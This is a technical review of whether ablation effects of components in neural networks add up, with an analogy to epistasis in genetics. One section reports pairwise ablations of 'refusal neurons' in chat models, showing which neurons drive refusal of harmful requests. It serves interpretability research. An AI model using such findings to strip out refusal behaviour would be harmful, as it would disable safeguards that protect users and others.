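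The ratio works only when the single effects have the same sign and clearly exceed the noise. It can also hide a complete dependence. Suppose two components have single effects of 1.00 and 0.02, and the smaller one acts only through the larger. The joint damage is then 1.00 and the single effects sum to 1.02, so the ratio is 0.98. This looks additive, even though ablating the larger component removes the smaller one's effect entirely.

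### Single neurons

*Perturbation Probing* reports pairwise ablations of neurons that make chat models refuse harmful requests. The score is the average logit of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of tokens that begin compliance, such as "Sure". The researchers zeroed the output weights of the 15 top-ranked neurons in each of four models, one at a time and in all 105 pairs. They report the size of the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the two individual effects, as a fraction of the joint effect.

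| Model | Average single effect (logits) | Mismatch, same layer | Mismatch, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

The researchers treat the last two rows as noise because the single effects are so small. If all three effects in a pair were independent noise of equal size, the mismatch would have a median of about 1.7, so values near 1 don't show whether the components interact.

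Qwen3-4B's neurons look almost perfectly additive, but the test was easy to pass. Its averages include only pairs in which at least one neuron had a single effect above 0.5. If the other neuron's effect is tiny, the departure from additivity is small even when that neuron acts only through the first. The ranking also favoured neurons that write directly toward the refusal tokens. The top 50 were all in the last seven of 36 layers, which leaves little later computation to combine their outputs.

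In Llama-3.1-8B, the mismatch was four times as large for neurons in different layers as for neurons in the same layer. A mismatch of 0.259 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.79 or 1.35, depending on its sign. *Perturbation Probing* argues that effects within a layer add exactly, because the neurons receive the same input and ablating one leaves the others' activations unchanged. Their outputs therefore add, but later layers and the final normalization can combine those outputs non-linearly, so the effects on the score need not add.

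In another test, researchers checked whether pairwise terms could correct predictions based on single neurons, using 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, they summed the interaction terms and compared the total with the shortfall of the single-neuron prediction. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so they concluded that the interactions don't add up to a useful correction. With 16 prompts, however, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.63, so the results don't rule out a fairly useful correction.

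Larger sets of neurons were less additive than pairs. Of the 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, 22 promote refusal and 28 suppress compliance. The joint effect of these two groups was within 12.6% of the sum of their separate effects, compared with about 2% for pairs.

The researchers also predicted the effect of ablating many neurons by adding up what each one writes directly toward the refusal tokens:

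| Neurons ablated | Measured ÷ predicted, Qwen3-4B | Measured ÷ predicted, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.37 |

Not all of the excess is interaction, because the prediction also omits each neuron's effects through later layers. The results also depend on the choice of score. The Qwen3-4B column is based on a weighted sum of the values in the final residual stream. Going from 50 to 1,000 neurons increased the change in that sum by 74%, but the drop in the logit gap by 145%.

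### A study with two signs

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) used pairwise interactions to sort MLP neurons into groups. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Pythia models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on three document-scoring tasks, such as rating how relevant a document is to a search query. To ablate a neuron, they reset its weights to their values before fine-tuning, which removes only what the neuron learned from the new task. An algorithm from game theory then grouped each neuron with the neurons it had the highest interaction scores with.

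The paper's main pairwise score is the negative of the interaction term used here. A positive score therefore means that the joint damage exceeds the sum of the individual damages, which the paper calls synergy and this report calls redundancy. The measure reported in the results, defined in an appendix, has the opposite sign and so equals the interaction term used here. But the appendix also describes a positive value as joint damage above the sum, which contradicts its formula.

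The explanation is probably right and the printed formula wrong, because the groups built to have high values on the main score also have the highest values on the reported measure. Under the printed formula, they should have the lowest. These groups average 0.09 to 0.16 per pair, random groups average about zero, and groups formed by clustering similar activations average −0.08 to −0.23.

The sizes are hard to use even with the sign settled. Chowdhury and colleagues compute the score by applying the final scoring weights directly to the residual stream just after the neurons' own layer, rather than using the model's final output. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus terms that the ablations don't change. Neurons in one layer don't affect each other's activations, so every pairwise term should be exactly zero. Chowdhury and colleagues don't explain where the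 non-zero values come from.

The groups seem to affect the models' performance. On the relevance task, ablating one group lowered NDCG, a measure of ranking quality between 0 and 1, by 0.14 to 0.17 on new queries. Ablating random groups with the same range of sizes lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02. But a large joint effect alone isn't evidence of interaction. It has to be compared with the sum of the members' individual effects.

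### Features in a single-cell model

In the Geneformer study described earlier, the average ratio was 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov also counted the results separately for each later feature that the ablations clearly affected, which gave 5,000 cases. The joint effect was below the sum in 94.1% of them, about equal to it in 5.8%, and above it in 0.14%, or seven cases. All of these cases come from the same eight triples, so they amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests.

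Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, which differs from the convention used here in more than terminology, because features that could replace one another would give ratios above 1. Each triple also took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so a chain in which the early feature acts partly through the later ones explains the results at least as well as duplication.

The measure is biased toward low ratios. Kendiukhov divides the absolute joint effect by the sum of the *absolute* single effects, so additive effects can give a ratio below 1 but never above it. For example, if one ablation raises a later feature by 0.5, another lowers it by 0.3, and the two together raise it by 0.2, the effects are exactly additive, but the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The network that defines the features also keeps only 32 of them active at a time, so a feature can drop straight to zero, after which no further ablation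 can lower it.

One comparison in the study suggests that the method accounts for part of the low ratios. Seven triples each combined features from a single biological pathway, and their average ratio was 0.59. The eighth mixed DNA repair with cell division, and its ratio was 0.56. If shared function caused the low ratios, the mixed triple should have had a ratio closer to 1, although one triple is too little evidence to be sure.

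### Groups of attention heads

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives a clear example of joint damage exceeding the sum of the individual damages. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories, with some passages in which a secret code appears and the model must later repeat it. Four heads in layer 0 attend to where the code first appears. The intact model gets 84.3% of the codes right.

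| Heads zeroed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head 3 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.247 |
| Sum of the four | 0.366 |
| All four together | 0.692 |

The ratio is 1.9. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%, so removing four heads at once did not by itself cause the damage. Heads in the same layer can't form a chain, and the original four all attend to the same information, so they can plausibly replace one another.

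But additive effects on the logits could also produce this pattern when the score is accuracy. Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 higher than that of the next-best answer, and each of the four heads contributes 2 to that margin. Removing any one head reduces the margin to 3, so the model still answers correctly. Removing all four reduces it to -3, so the model answers incorrectly, even though the heads' effects on the margin are additive. Repeating the ablations with a logit score, and measuring the six pairs of heads, would show how much of the 1.9 comes from accuracy's threshold.

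Xu's results for a 124-million-parameter model suggest the opposite. The task was to continue a repeated pair of random tokens, which the intact model did correctly only 16.1% of the time. Zeroing six heads together lowered accuracy by 15.3 points. Zeroed alone, three of them lowered it by 5 to 10 points each and the other three by at most 1 point each, so the single effects sum to between about 15 and 33 points. The ratio of the joint effect to this sum is between about 0.5 and 1. Accuracy could fall by at most 16.1 points, so the heads would look complementary whenever their single effects summed to more than that.

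*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a similar contrast between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. It groups heads into communities by how strongly each head can read what another writes, measured from the weights alone. In each model, one community contains the five strongest induction heads. The study replaced heads' outputs with their means and reports the share of the induction gain lost. The induction gain is how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears.

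| Heads ablated | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 4.7% |
| Rest of the community | 72.9% (25 heads) | 75.4% (42 heads) |
| Whole community | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Joint damage ÷ sum | 0.71 | 1.17 |

In GPT-2 small, the five induction heads contribute 60.8% of the gain when the rest of the community is intact and 21.8% when it is removed. Much of this difference probably arises because induction heads use the output of head 4.11, a previous-token head in the rest of the community. In GPT-2 medium, the five heads contribute only 4.7% with the others intact and 18.0% without them, as one would expect if the others can partly replace them.

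The paper's claim that ablating the whole community destroys far more than the sum of its parts is false for these two parts in GPT-2 small, though it may well be true of individual heads. The paper describes the other 25 heads as nearly inert one at a time, but together they account for 72.9% of the gain. Those 25 heads can therefore be redundant with one another and complementary to the induction heads, so a group's ratio depends on how the researcher divides the group.

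### Components in different layers

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, studied interactions between heads and MLP blocks on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. Khemais used zero ablation and measured performance by a logit difference, searching for a small circuit separately for each of five pairs of names. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP block, and in each of these Khemais ablated the first head and the first MLP block that the search had found.

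| Names | Order of the two components | Relative size of interaction | Joint effect compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | MLP block, then head | 0.124 | Larger |
| Alice and Bob | MLP block, then head | 0.327 | Larger |
| Sarah and Tom | Head, then MLP block | 0.066 | Smaller |

These figures cover one pair of components for each pair of names, so they give only a rough idea of how large the interactions are. The circuits also varied between pairs of names. One head appeared in all five circuits and another in four, but the other 16 components each appeared in three or fewer. A pair of components that interacts strongly for one pair of names may therefore be missing from the circuit for another.

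Khemais has much more data, from five small transformers trained on a synthetic task and 18 sets of components that span at least two layers. With everything ablated in one layer counted as a single component, the sum of the layers' separate effects differed from the joint effect by a median of 0.59 logits. A cruder prediction, which sums the components' direct contributions and leaves out any reaction in the rest of the network, was off by a median of only 0.30 logits.

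Adding up each layer's measured effect gives a worse prediction than ignoring the network's reactions, probably because each measured effect includes the responses of later components, and those responses needn't add. If two ablations each trigger the same compensation downstream, the sum counts it twice. In one set, with a head in each of two layers, the reactions to the separate ablations totaled 3.85 logits, but the direct prediction for the joint ablation, which ignores reactions, was off by only 0.11.

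Using the weights alone, without ablations, Khemais derives an upper bound on the curvature of an MLP block and its normalization. The bound limits part of the interaction between a head and the MLP block in its own layer. In the small transformers, it was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature that Khemais found by sampling, so it is far too loose to predict the size of a real interaction.

### Activity statistics measure something else

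Some studies, such as Bouchaffra's with its entropy score for attention heads, look for redundancy or synergy in what components do on ordinary inputs, without removing any of them. These measures can give completely different results from ablation. For example, two neurons with identical activations carry fully redundant information, but their interaction term is zero if the score used in the ablation adds their outputs. If that score multiplies their outputs instead, even neurons that vary independently, and so have no correlation, will interact.

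*Hedonic Neurons* compares the two approaches. Alongside the ablation score, Chowdhury and colleagues tried one that needs no ablation:

(1 − |cosine similarity of the output weights|) × correlation of the activations.

The score is high for neurons that fire together but write in different directions. On the relevance task, ablating a group built from this score lowered ranking quality by 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for groups built from ablations and 0.03 to 0.04 for ordinary clusters. Activity therefore helps to find neurons that matter, although the clusters also differed in size. It doesn't show whether ablating the neurons together will do more or less damage than the sum of ablating each one alone.

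Connections in the weights have the same limitation. *The Communication Map* finds that pairs of neurons in which one's output weights align closely with the other's input weights have a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. One neuron may well be driving the other, but the pair's interaction term also depends on what the rest of the network does with their outputs.

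### Where additivity is a fair approximation

The table puts the usable results on the common scale. Where a study gives no sign, both possible ratios appear.

| Study | Components | Score and ablation | Sets measured | Joint damage ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perturbation Probing* | Late neurons, Qwen3-4B | Logits, zero | Filtered from 105 pairs | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| *Perturbation Probing* | Neurons in different layers, Llama-3.1-8B | Logits, zero | Part of 105 pairs | 0.79 or 1.35 |
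| Kendiukhov | Features, Geneformer | Change in later features, zero | 8 triples and their pairs | 0.59 (triples), 0.74 (pairs) |
| Xu | Four heads, 51M model | Accuracy, zero | 1 set | 1.9 |
| Xu | Six heads, 124M model | Accuracy, zero | 1 set | 0.5 to 1 |
| *The Communication Map* | Two groups of heads, GPT-2 small | Induction gain, mean | 1 pair of groups | 0.71 |
| *The Communication Map* | Two groups of heads, GPT-2 medium | Induction gain, mean | 1 pair of groups | 1.17 |

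For a few neurons near the end of a network, scored in logits, the sum of the single effects should usually be within a few percent of the joint effect. Across layers, errors of 25% or more are not unusual. For groups of heads with related functions, the sum can be too large or too small by a factor of two, and the direction of the error can differ between models. A new measurement with a ratio of 0.7 or 1.3 between the summed and joint effects is therefore ordinary. A ratio above 2 or below 0.5 would be unusual, and the first thing to check is whether the score has hit a floor or crossed a threshold.

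### How choosing components changes the result

None of these studies measured a random sample of pairs. The researchers first picked components that seemed important or related, and how they picked them affected which interactions they could find.

Ranking components by single effect leaves out dormant backups and favours chains, because every link in a chain has a large single effect. In a network with one chain and one backup pair, the top two components are the chain's two links. Their ratio is 0.5, so the researcher would conclude that the network is complementary.

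A search like Khemais's has a similar bias. It repeatedly adds the component that restores the most performance. Once it has restored one of two interchangeable heads, restoring the other gains nothing, so the second head stays out of the circuit. *Perturbation Probing* instead ranks neurons by what they write directly to the output, which favours neurons with few later components to interact with.

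Choosing components that behave alike has the opposite effect. Xu's four heads all attend to the same position, which makes it more likely that they can replace one another. Chowdhury and colleagues choose neurons by the interaction score itself, so their groups would have above-average interactions even if every score were noise, unless they measured the pairs again on fresh data.

Noise can bias the measured interaction even when the components don't interact. Suppose a researcher screens 100 components that do nothing, and each measured single effect has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The two largest effects will average about 0.05 and 0.04. If the researcher keeps those values and measures only the joint damage on new prompts, that damage will average zero, and the pair will seem to have an interaction term of about +0.09. Measuring all four scores again on the same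 new prompts removes this bias.

Most components do almost nothing on a given task, so adding only random pairs isn't a good solution. In GPT-2 small, ablating 30 random heads typically removed only 2% to 3% of the induction gain. A better supplement is to pair each important component with several random ones from the rest of the network, which may reveal a dormant backup. Reporting these pairs separately from the pairs of important components shows whether a strong interaction is typical of the network or only of the components the researcher chose.

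## What a large interaction term says about a shared bottleneck

Researchers who find a large interaction term between two components usually infer that both depend on a shared bottleneck, a narrow channel or computation that the effects of both must pass through. This inference seems natural whether the term is positive or negative. If ablating both components together does less damage than the sum of ablating each alone, both ablations may block the same path. If it does more, both components may do the same job for the same later component.

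Recent papers have treated joint effects both below and above the sum of the separate effects as evidence of overlap. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports ablations of attention heads and MLP components in several medical language models. In one of them, AlphaMed-8B, the separate effects sum to about 7.6 and the joint effect is 1.8 lower. The paper takes this shortfall as a sign that the head and MLP pathways overlap, but warns that it is a single unreplicated measurement. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* instead calls joint damage above the sum "the signature of redundancy".

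### What can cause each sign

| Sign | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | One component feeds the other | Induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6 in the IOI circuit |
| Positive | A later step needs both | A neuron that responds only when two features are present |
| Positive | One component holds back harm that the other does | The self-loop on neuron 0 and its input from neuron −4 in the Space Invaders network |
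| Positive | The score has hit its floor | A reasoning model that already scores 0 after one ablation |
| Negative | One component can take over from the other | Head 10.2 and the name movers |
| Negative | One component does more harm when the other is present | Negative name mover 10.7 and head 8.6 |
| Negative | Normalization amplifies whatever remains | Two heads in the last layer |
| Negative | The score has slack | Accuracy that stays the same until the right answer loses its lead |

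The causes involving a floor or slack aren't about the network's internal wiring at all.

Backup is the best-known cause of a negative term. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so training with missing parts can't explain it. But they also found late MLP layers that lower the score of whichever token the model currently ranks highest. If an ablation weakens that token, these layers suppress it less, so its score falls by less than expected even though no component has taken over another's job.

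Normalization can look like a backup even when no later component could act as one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied Pythia models, in which each layer's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm comes after the last layer's heads. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually reduces that length, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of everything that remains.

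For example, suppose two heads in the last layer each write 2 units toward the right answer, and the rest of the stream is 3 units long in an unrelated direction. Let the logit be 10 times the stream's component toward the right answer, divided by the stream's total length.

| Intact | Right-answer part | Length of stream | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 4 | 5 | 8.0 |
| One head | 2 | 3.61 | 5.5 |
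| Neither | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either head alone lowers the logit by 2.5, and removing both lowers it by 8.0, so the interaction term is about −3.1. The heads look like strong backups for each other, although neither responds to the other's absence. If LayerNorm divided by 5 in every run, the logits would be 8 with both heads, 4 with one and 0 with neither, and the effects would add exactly.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, in which the rest of a network offsets part of an ablation's effect. They examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head contributed most. Zero ablation reduced the LayerNorm divisor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and resample ablation on 91%.

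The sign can be ambiguous even for one head's interaction with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive term for both head 5.5 and head 10.7. Head 5.5 carries a signal that matters only if later heads use it, while head 10.7 works against the right answer and other heads partly counteract it.

### The score alone can produce either sign

Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, in a task with two options, where probability = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Their effects on the logit are additive by construction. Here is the same pair on two prompts, an easy one where the logit starts at 0 and a hard one where it starts at −4:

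| Prompt | Score | Neither | One | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Logit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Easy | Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Easy | Log probability | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Hard | Logit | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| Hard | Log probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

The probability curve is S-shaped and flattens at both ends. On the easy prompt, the first component brings the probability to 0.88, so the second can add at most 0.12. On the hard prompt, the first component raises the probability only slightly, and the second has a much larger effect. On the hard prompt alone, the pair is additive, complementary or redundant depending on which of three ordinary scores the researcher picked. Averaging the probability over both prompts gives an interaction term of zero because the terms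 for the two prompts cancel, so the zero doesn't show that the components combine additively in the network.

Accuracy is worse because its cutoff can make additive effects look redundant, as it may have done for Xu's four heads, or like a chain. For example, if the model answers the easy prompt correctly only when the logit is above 3, accuracy is 1 with both components intact and 0 with one or neither, as it would be for a chain.

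Geneticists ran into this problem long ago, because they measure interactions by deleting two genes separately and together. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* compares two common measures on the same yeast data and finds that they give different results. Zero interaction means that the single mutants' growth rates multiply under one measure, and that their losses add under the other. If each deletion halves the growth rate and the double deletion leaves a quarter, the first measure gives zero interaction and the second gives +0.25. Neither the multiplicative nor the additive scale is the true one. Heydari (2014), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Inferring Genetic Interactions in Yeast*, points out that the two models are equivalent with suitable scaling, since logarithms turn products into sums.

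### One curve can make everything interact

In genetics, epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. If we replace mutations with ablations, the usual formula for epistasis between two mutations becomes the interaction term, with the same sign. Global epistasis is the special case in which mutations contribute additively to a hidden quantity and a single curve turns that quantity into the measured trait. Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, define it somewhat more broadly, as any simple underlying function passed through an increasing curve. They show that the curve can turn a few interactions into many.

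Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total through a gently flattening curve. The standard analysis yielded interactions of every order up to four. A biologist could easily have taken one of these, linking mutations 1, 2, 4 and 5, for a real four-way mechanism.

The sign of the interaction depends on which way the curve bends. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* gives two examples. If the trait is e^λ, where λ is the hidden sum, each helpful mutation adds more when others are present, whereas if the trait is 1 − e^(−λ), each adds less. For network components, the first curve would make every pair of helpful components complementary, and the second would make every such pair redundant.

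Real traits often have such a curve, but it rarely explains all of the interaction. Sailer and Harms reanalysed seven experimental data sets and found a nonlinear scale in five. After they corrected for it, interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven and accounted for 2% to 31% of the variation.

### The pattern a common curve leaves

Suppose component i adds aᵢ to a hidden sum, the sum is L when everything is intact, and the score is g(sum) for some smooth curve g. If the contributions are small,

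g(L − a) ≈ g(L) − g′a + ½g″a²,

where g′ is the slope of the curve at L and g″ is its curvature. When we put this into the four scores for components i and j, the constants and the slope terms cancel:

Δᵢⱼ ≈ ½g″[(aᵢ + aⱼ)² − aᵢ² − aⱼ²] = g″aᵢaⱼ.

Russo, Husain and Murugan (2024), in *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems*, derive this result for mutations. Every entry in the pairwise ablation matrix is then one number for the row times one number for the column, times a constant. Such a matrix has rank one. (The diagonal doesn't count, because no component forms a pair with itself.) For any four components, this means that

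Δ₁₂Δ₃₄ = Δ₁₃Δ₂₄ = Δ₁₄Δ₂₃,

since each product equals (g″)²a₁a₂a₃a₄. At least four components are necessary, because any three non-zero terms fit the pattern.

The four early MLP blocks in the Greater-Than circuit provide a test. The products are

- MLP0–MLP1 times MLP2–MLP3: 0.286 × (−0.134) = −0.038
- MLP0–MLP2 times MLP1–MLP3: 0.391 × 0.039 = +0.015
- MLP0–MLP3 times MLP1–MLP2: 0.361 × (−0.216) = −0.078

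The three products should be equal and are not. Large contributions could make the approximation inaccurate, but if the curve bends in only one direction, the products must have the same sign however large the contributions are. A single curve is therefore an unlikely explanation for these six terms. It is still possible, because the pattern holds only within a prompt and the published terms are averages over 1,000 prompts. Averaging can destroy the pattern if the blocks contribute in different proportions on different prompts. A researcher who has saved the per-prompt scores can test each prompt separately.

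Two other predictions hold for contributions of any size, provided g always increases. The first is that other missing components change a component's effect only by changing the current score. If two different ablations leave the network with the same score, ablating i next should lower the score by the same amount in both cases. Russo and colleagues describe a yeast experiment with this pattern, in which the starting strain's fitness strongly predicted a mutation's effect, whatever mutations the strain already had.

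The other prediction is that no component switches between helping and hurting, but head 10.7 does. It lowers the logit difference in the intact model, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it raises the difference by 0.27 once the name movers are removed. The heads outside the IOI circuit also switch, from helping to hurting, when the circuit is removed. Averaging could cause a reversal if a component helps on some prompts and hurts on others. That is unlikely for the outside heads, which hurt on most individual prompts once the circuit is gone.

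The four scores for a single pair usually can't rule out that the score is an increasing curve applied to a hidden sum of the two components' contributions. If each component helps both with and without the other, such a curve always exists. Assigning the larger contribution to the component with the larger single effect puts the four sums in the same order as the four scores, so an increasing curve can pass through all of them. Such a curve exists for MLP1 and MLP2 in the Greater-Than circuit, even though their interaction term is clearly negative, so the only evidence against a curve is the comparison with other pairs.

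### Specific interactions that look like a curve

Genuine interactions can also be mistaken for a curve. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, simulated twelve mutations with additive effects, only four pairwise interactions, and no curve. When they plotted the simulated trait against the best additive prediction, the points still bent noticeably. Fitting a curve and correcting for it would have obscured the genuine interactions.

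They also note that a curve can always be replaced by specific interactions, and vice versa, so the choice depends on which description is simpler and whether there is an independent reason to expect a curve. They recommend checking three things before transforming any data, namely whether the effects should add, whether the measurements are within the range the experiment can detect, and whether a few specific interactions cause the bend.

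This advice is easy to apply to language models because the curve from logits to probabilities is known, so a researcher can score in logits without estimating it. Other curves, such as the one LayerNorm creates, are harder to write down in advance. *MoCHI*, a tool for analysing mutation experiments, fits a common curve and pairwise interactions together. Its developers tested it on 3,072 variants of a segment of a human gene. The same kind of fit should work for ablated networks, given enough scores.

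Even a good fit to a common curve doesn't prove that a bottleneck exists. Russo and colleagues mention models in which many components interact at random, and these also produce patterns that look like global epistasis.

### Interactions confined to a few components

Every component of a transformer affects the answer through the final residual stream, the final LayerNorm and the output weights, so the fact that two components share this bottleneck doesn't distinguish them from any other pair. A useful claim has to specify a particular bottleneck and which components don't depend on it. The evidence then has to show strong interactions among the components that share the bottleneck and weak ones elsewhere.

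Low rank in an interaction matrix doesn't show where the bottleneck is. In an ecological example from Russo and colleagues, many species affect one another only by competing for K resources, so their interaction matrix has rank K. The same should hold approximately for network components that write into a channel with K dimensions. A curve at the output and a one-dimensional channel deep inside the network are both cases of K = 1.

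Gong and colleagues made the right kind of comparison for the IOI backups. They ablated the three name movers and ranked the other heads by how much the size of their effects grew. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. If the growth depended only on how badly the model was damaged, ablating any other heads with the same overall effect should have produced a similar ranking. To test this, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. When they ablated these sets instead, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 40% of the time, no better than chance.

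The comparison somewhat favours the name movers, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by knocking out those same three heads. It still shows that general damage doesn't activate the backups. LayerNorm doesn't explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held its divisors at their intact values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the other heads' average growth fell below zero.

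Yeast geneticists use a plot to find specific interactions of this kind. As Heydari explains, they measure the fitness of thousands of strains, each missing one gene, with and without an extra mutation. Most genes don't interact with that mutation, so most strains fall along a straight line, and the ones far from it are candidates for an interaction. For a network, we can plot each component's effect with j ablated against its effect with j intact. To a first approximation, a common curve changes all the effects by the same factor, so the points fall on a line through the origin.

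Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements are enough for a small version of this plot. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 shrinks the effect of head 5.5 by 46%, head 4.11 by 56%, head 10.7 by 50% and head 11.10 by 51%. Two of these heads help the task and two hurt it, but all four lose about half their effect. Other heads are further from the line, as head 0.1 loses 28% of its effect and head 5.8 loses 82%.

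The full table of 11 heads against the four S-inhibition heads is also close to rank one. Multiplying one number per row by one number per column reproduces 98% of the sum of squares of the 44 terms. A few large terms dominate that figure, and some of the smaller ones fit poorly. For heads 5.5 and 5.9 with S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, the two diagonal products, which would be equal in a rank-one table, are 0.059 and 0.033.

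A product fits better than a common upward-bending curve. The curve would explain this table, but it would also make the upstream heads complementary to one another, whereas heads 3.0 and 5.5 are redundant in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. The comparison is rough because that study used a different replacement value and different contexts. Suppose the score is U × S, where U is the sum of the 11 heads' contributions and S is the sum of the S-inhibition heads' contributions. The interaction term between a head in U and a head in S is then the product of their contributions, and the term between two heads in the same group is zero. The terms between the two groups therefore form a rank-one block. This model leaves out the redundancy between heads 3.0 and 5.5, but it is much closer to a specific bottleneck than a curve that affects everything.

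The table would be stronger evidence of a shared bottleneck if it also included heads with similar single effects but no expected connection to the S-inhibition heads. If their interaction terms were near zero, the table would show where the block of large terms ends.

The product also doesn't show which component comes first. Head 5.5 comes before the S-inhibition heads and head 10.7 comes after them, but both fit the same pattern.

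### A chain and a threshold give identical results

In a chain, B works only on what A produces. In a threshold network, A and B work independently, and a third component, C, produces the answer only if it receives both outputs. Here are the scores:

| Intact | Chain | Threshold | Two additive logit effects, with a high cutoff for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
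| Only B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction term | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In the threshold network, C is a shared bottleneck in the usual sense, a separate part that both components feed. The chain has no such part, because A acts through B. In the last column, the components don't interact inside the network, and their apparent interaction comes only from the cutoff. More prompts, smaller error bars or a different interaction index won't separate the three cases, because every index is computed from the same four scores. Telling them apart requires a different kind of intervention, such as changing what one component receives from another.

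Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify connections in a circuit as AND, OR or ADDER gates. An AND gate has the scores in the table, an OR gate has those of the backup pair, and an ADDER gate's inputs contribute additively. To identify the gates, they extract one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. If the two searches don't use matching importance cutoffs, the method misclassifies some ADDER connections.

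The gate definitions assume that the inputs feed a common receiver. The ablation results show which kind of gate fits if that wiring is correct, but not whether it is correct. A researcher who starts with two heads and an interaction term of +1 doesn't yet know whether there is a common receiver.

### A shared channel can leave no interaction

Two components can also depend completely on the same bottleneck and have an interaction term of zero. Suppose A writes 2 into a channel and B writes 1, the channel carries the sum, and the score is three times that sum. The scores are 9 with both intact, 6 with only A, 3 with only B and 0 with neither, so the interaction term is 9 − 6 − 3 + 0 = 0. Blocking the channel would still remove both components' contributions. This is an ADDER gate, and the zero term agrees with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' result that interactions vanish when everything downstream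 is affine.

Transformers come close to this near the output. Rushing and Nanda explain that if LayerNorm's scaling is treated as fixed, the logit for the right answer is a constant plus the sum of what each component writes toward that answer. These contributions all pass through a single direction in the residual stream, the narrowest possible bottleneck. This helps explain why pairs of refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B had nearly additive effects, even though they write toward the same tokens.

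Whether a shared channel shows up depends on how later components read it and over what range. Let A and B each write 2 into a channel, so that it carries 4, 2 or 0, and let a ReLU neuron output whatever exceeds its threshold:

| Threshold | Both intact | One intact | Neither | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The wiring is the same in each row, and both components depend on the same neuron. The interaction term is zero in the first row because all four runs stay on the linear part of the neuron's response.

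Geneticists allow for more than one explanation when two mutations show no significant interaction. *EFN-4/Ephrin converges with SAX-3/Robo, UNC-6/Netrin, and Heparan Sulfate Proteoglycan signaling*, a study of how certain nerve cells migrate in a roundworm, compares double mutants with what the single mutants predict. It treats a significantly larger defect as a sign of redundant genes in parallel pathways. If the difference is not significant, the genes may act in the same pathway or in unrelated ones. The same two explanations are possible for a near-zero interaction term between two heads.

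### What a non-zero term does establish

For a given score, replacement value, context and set of prompts, a non-zero interaction term means that replacing components i and j together changes the score by a different amount than the sum of the changes from replacing each alone. There must be a nonlinear step between the components and the final number, and it may be in the score itself.

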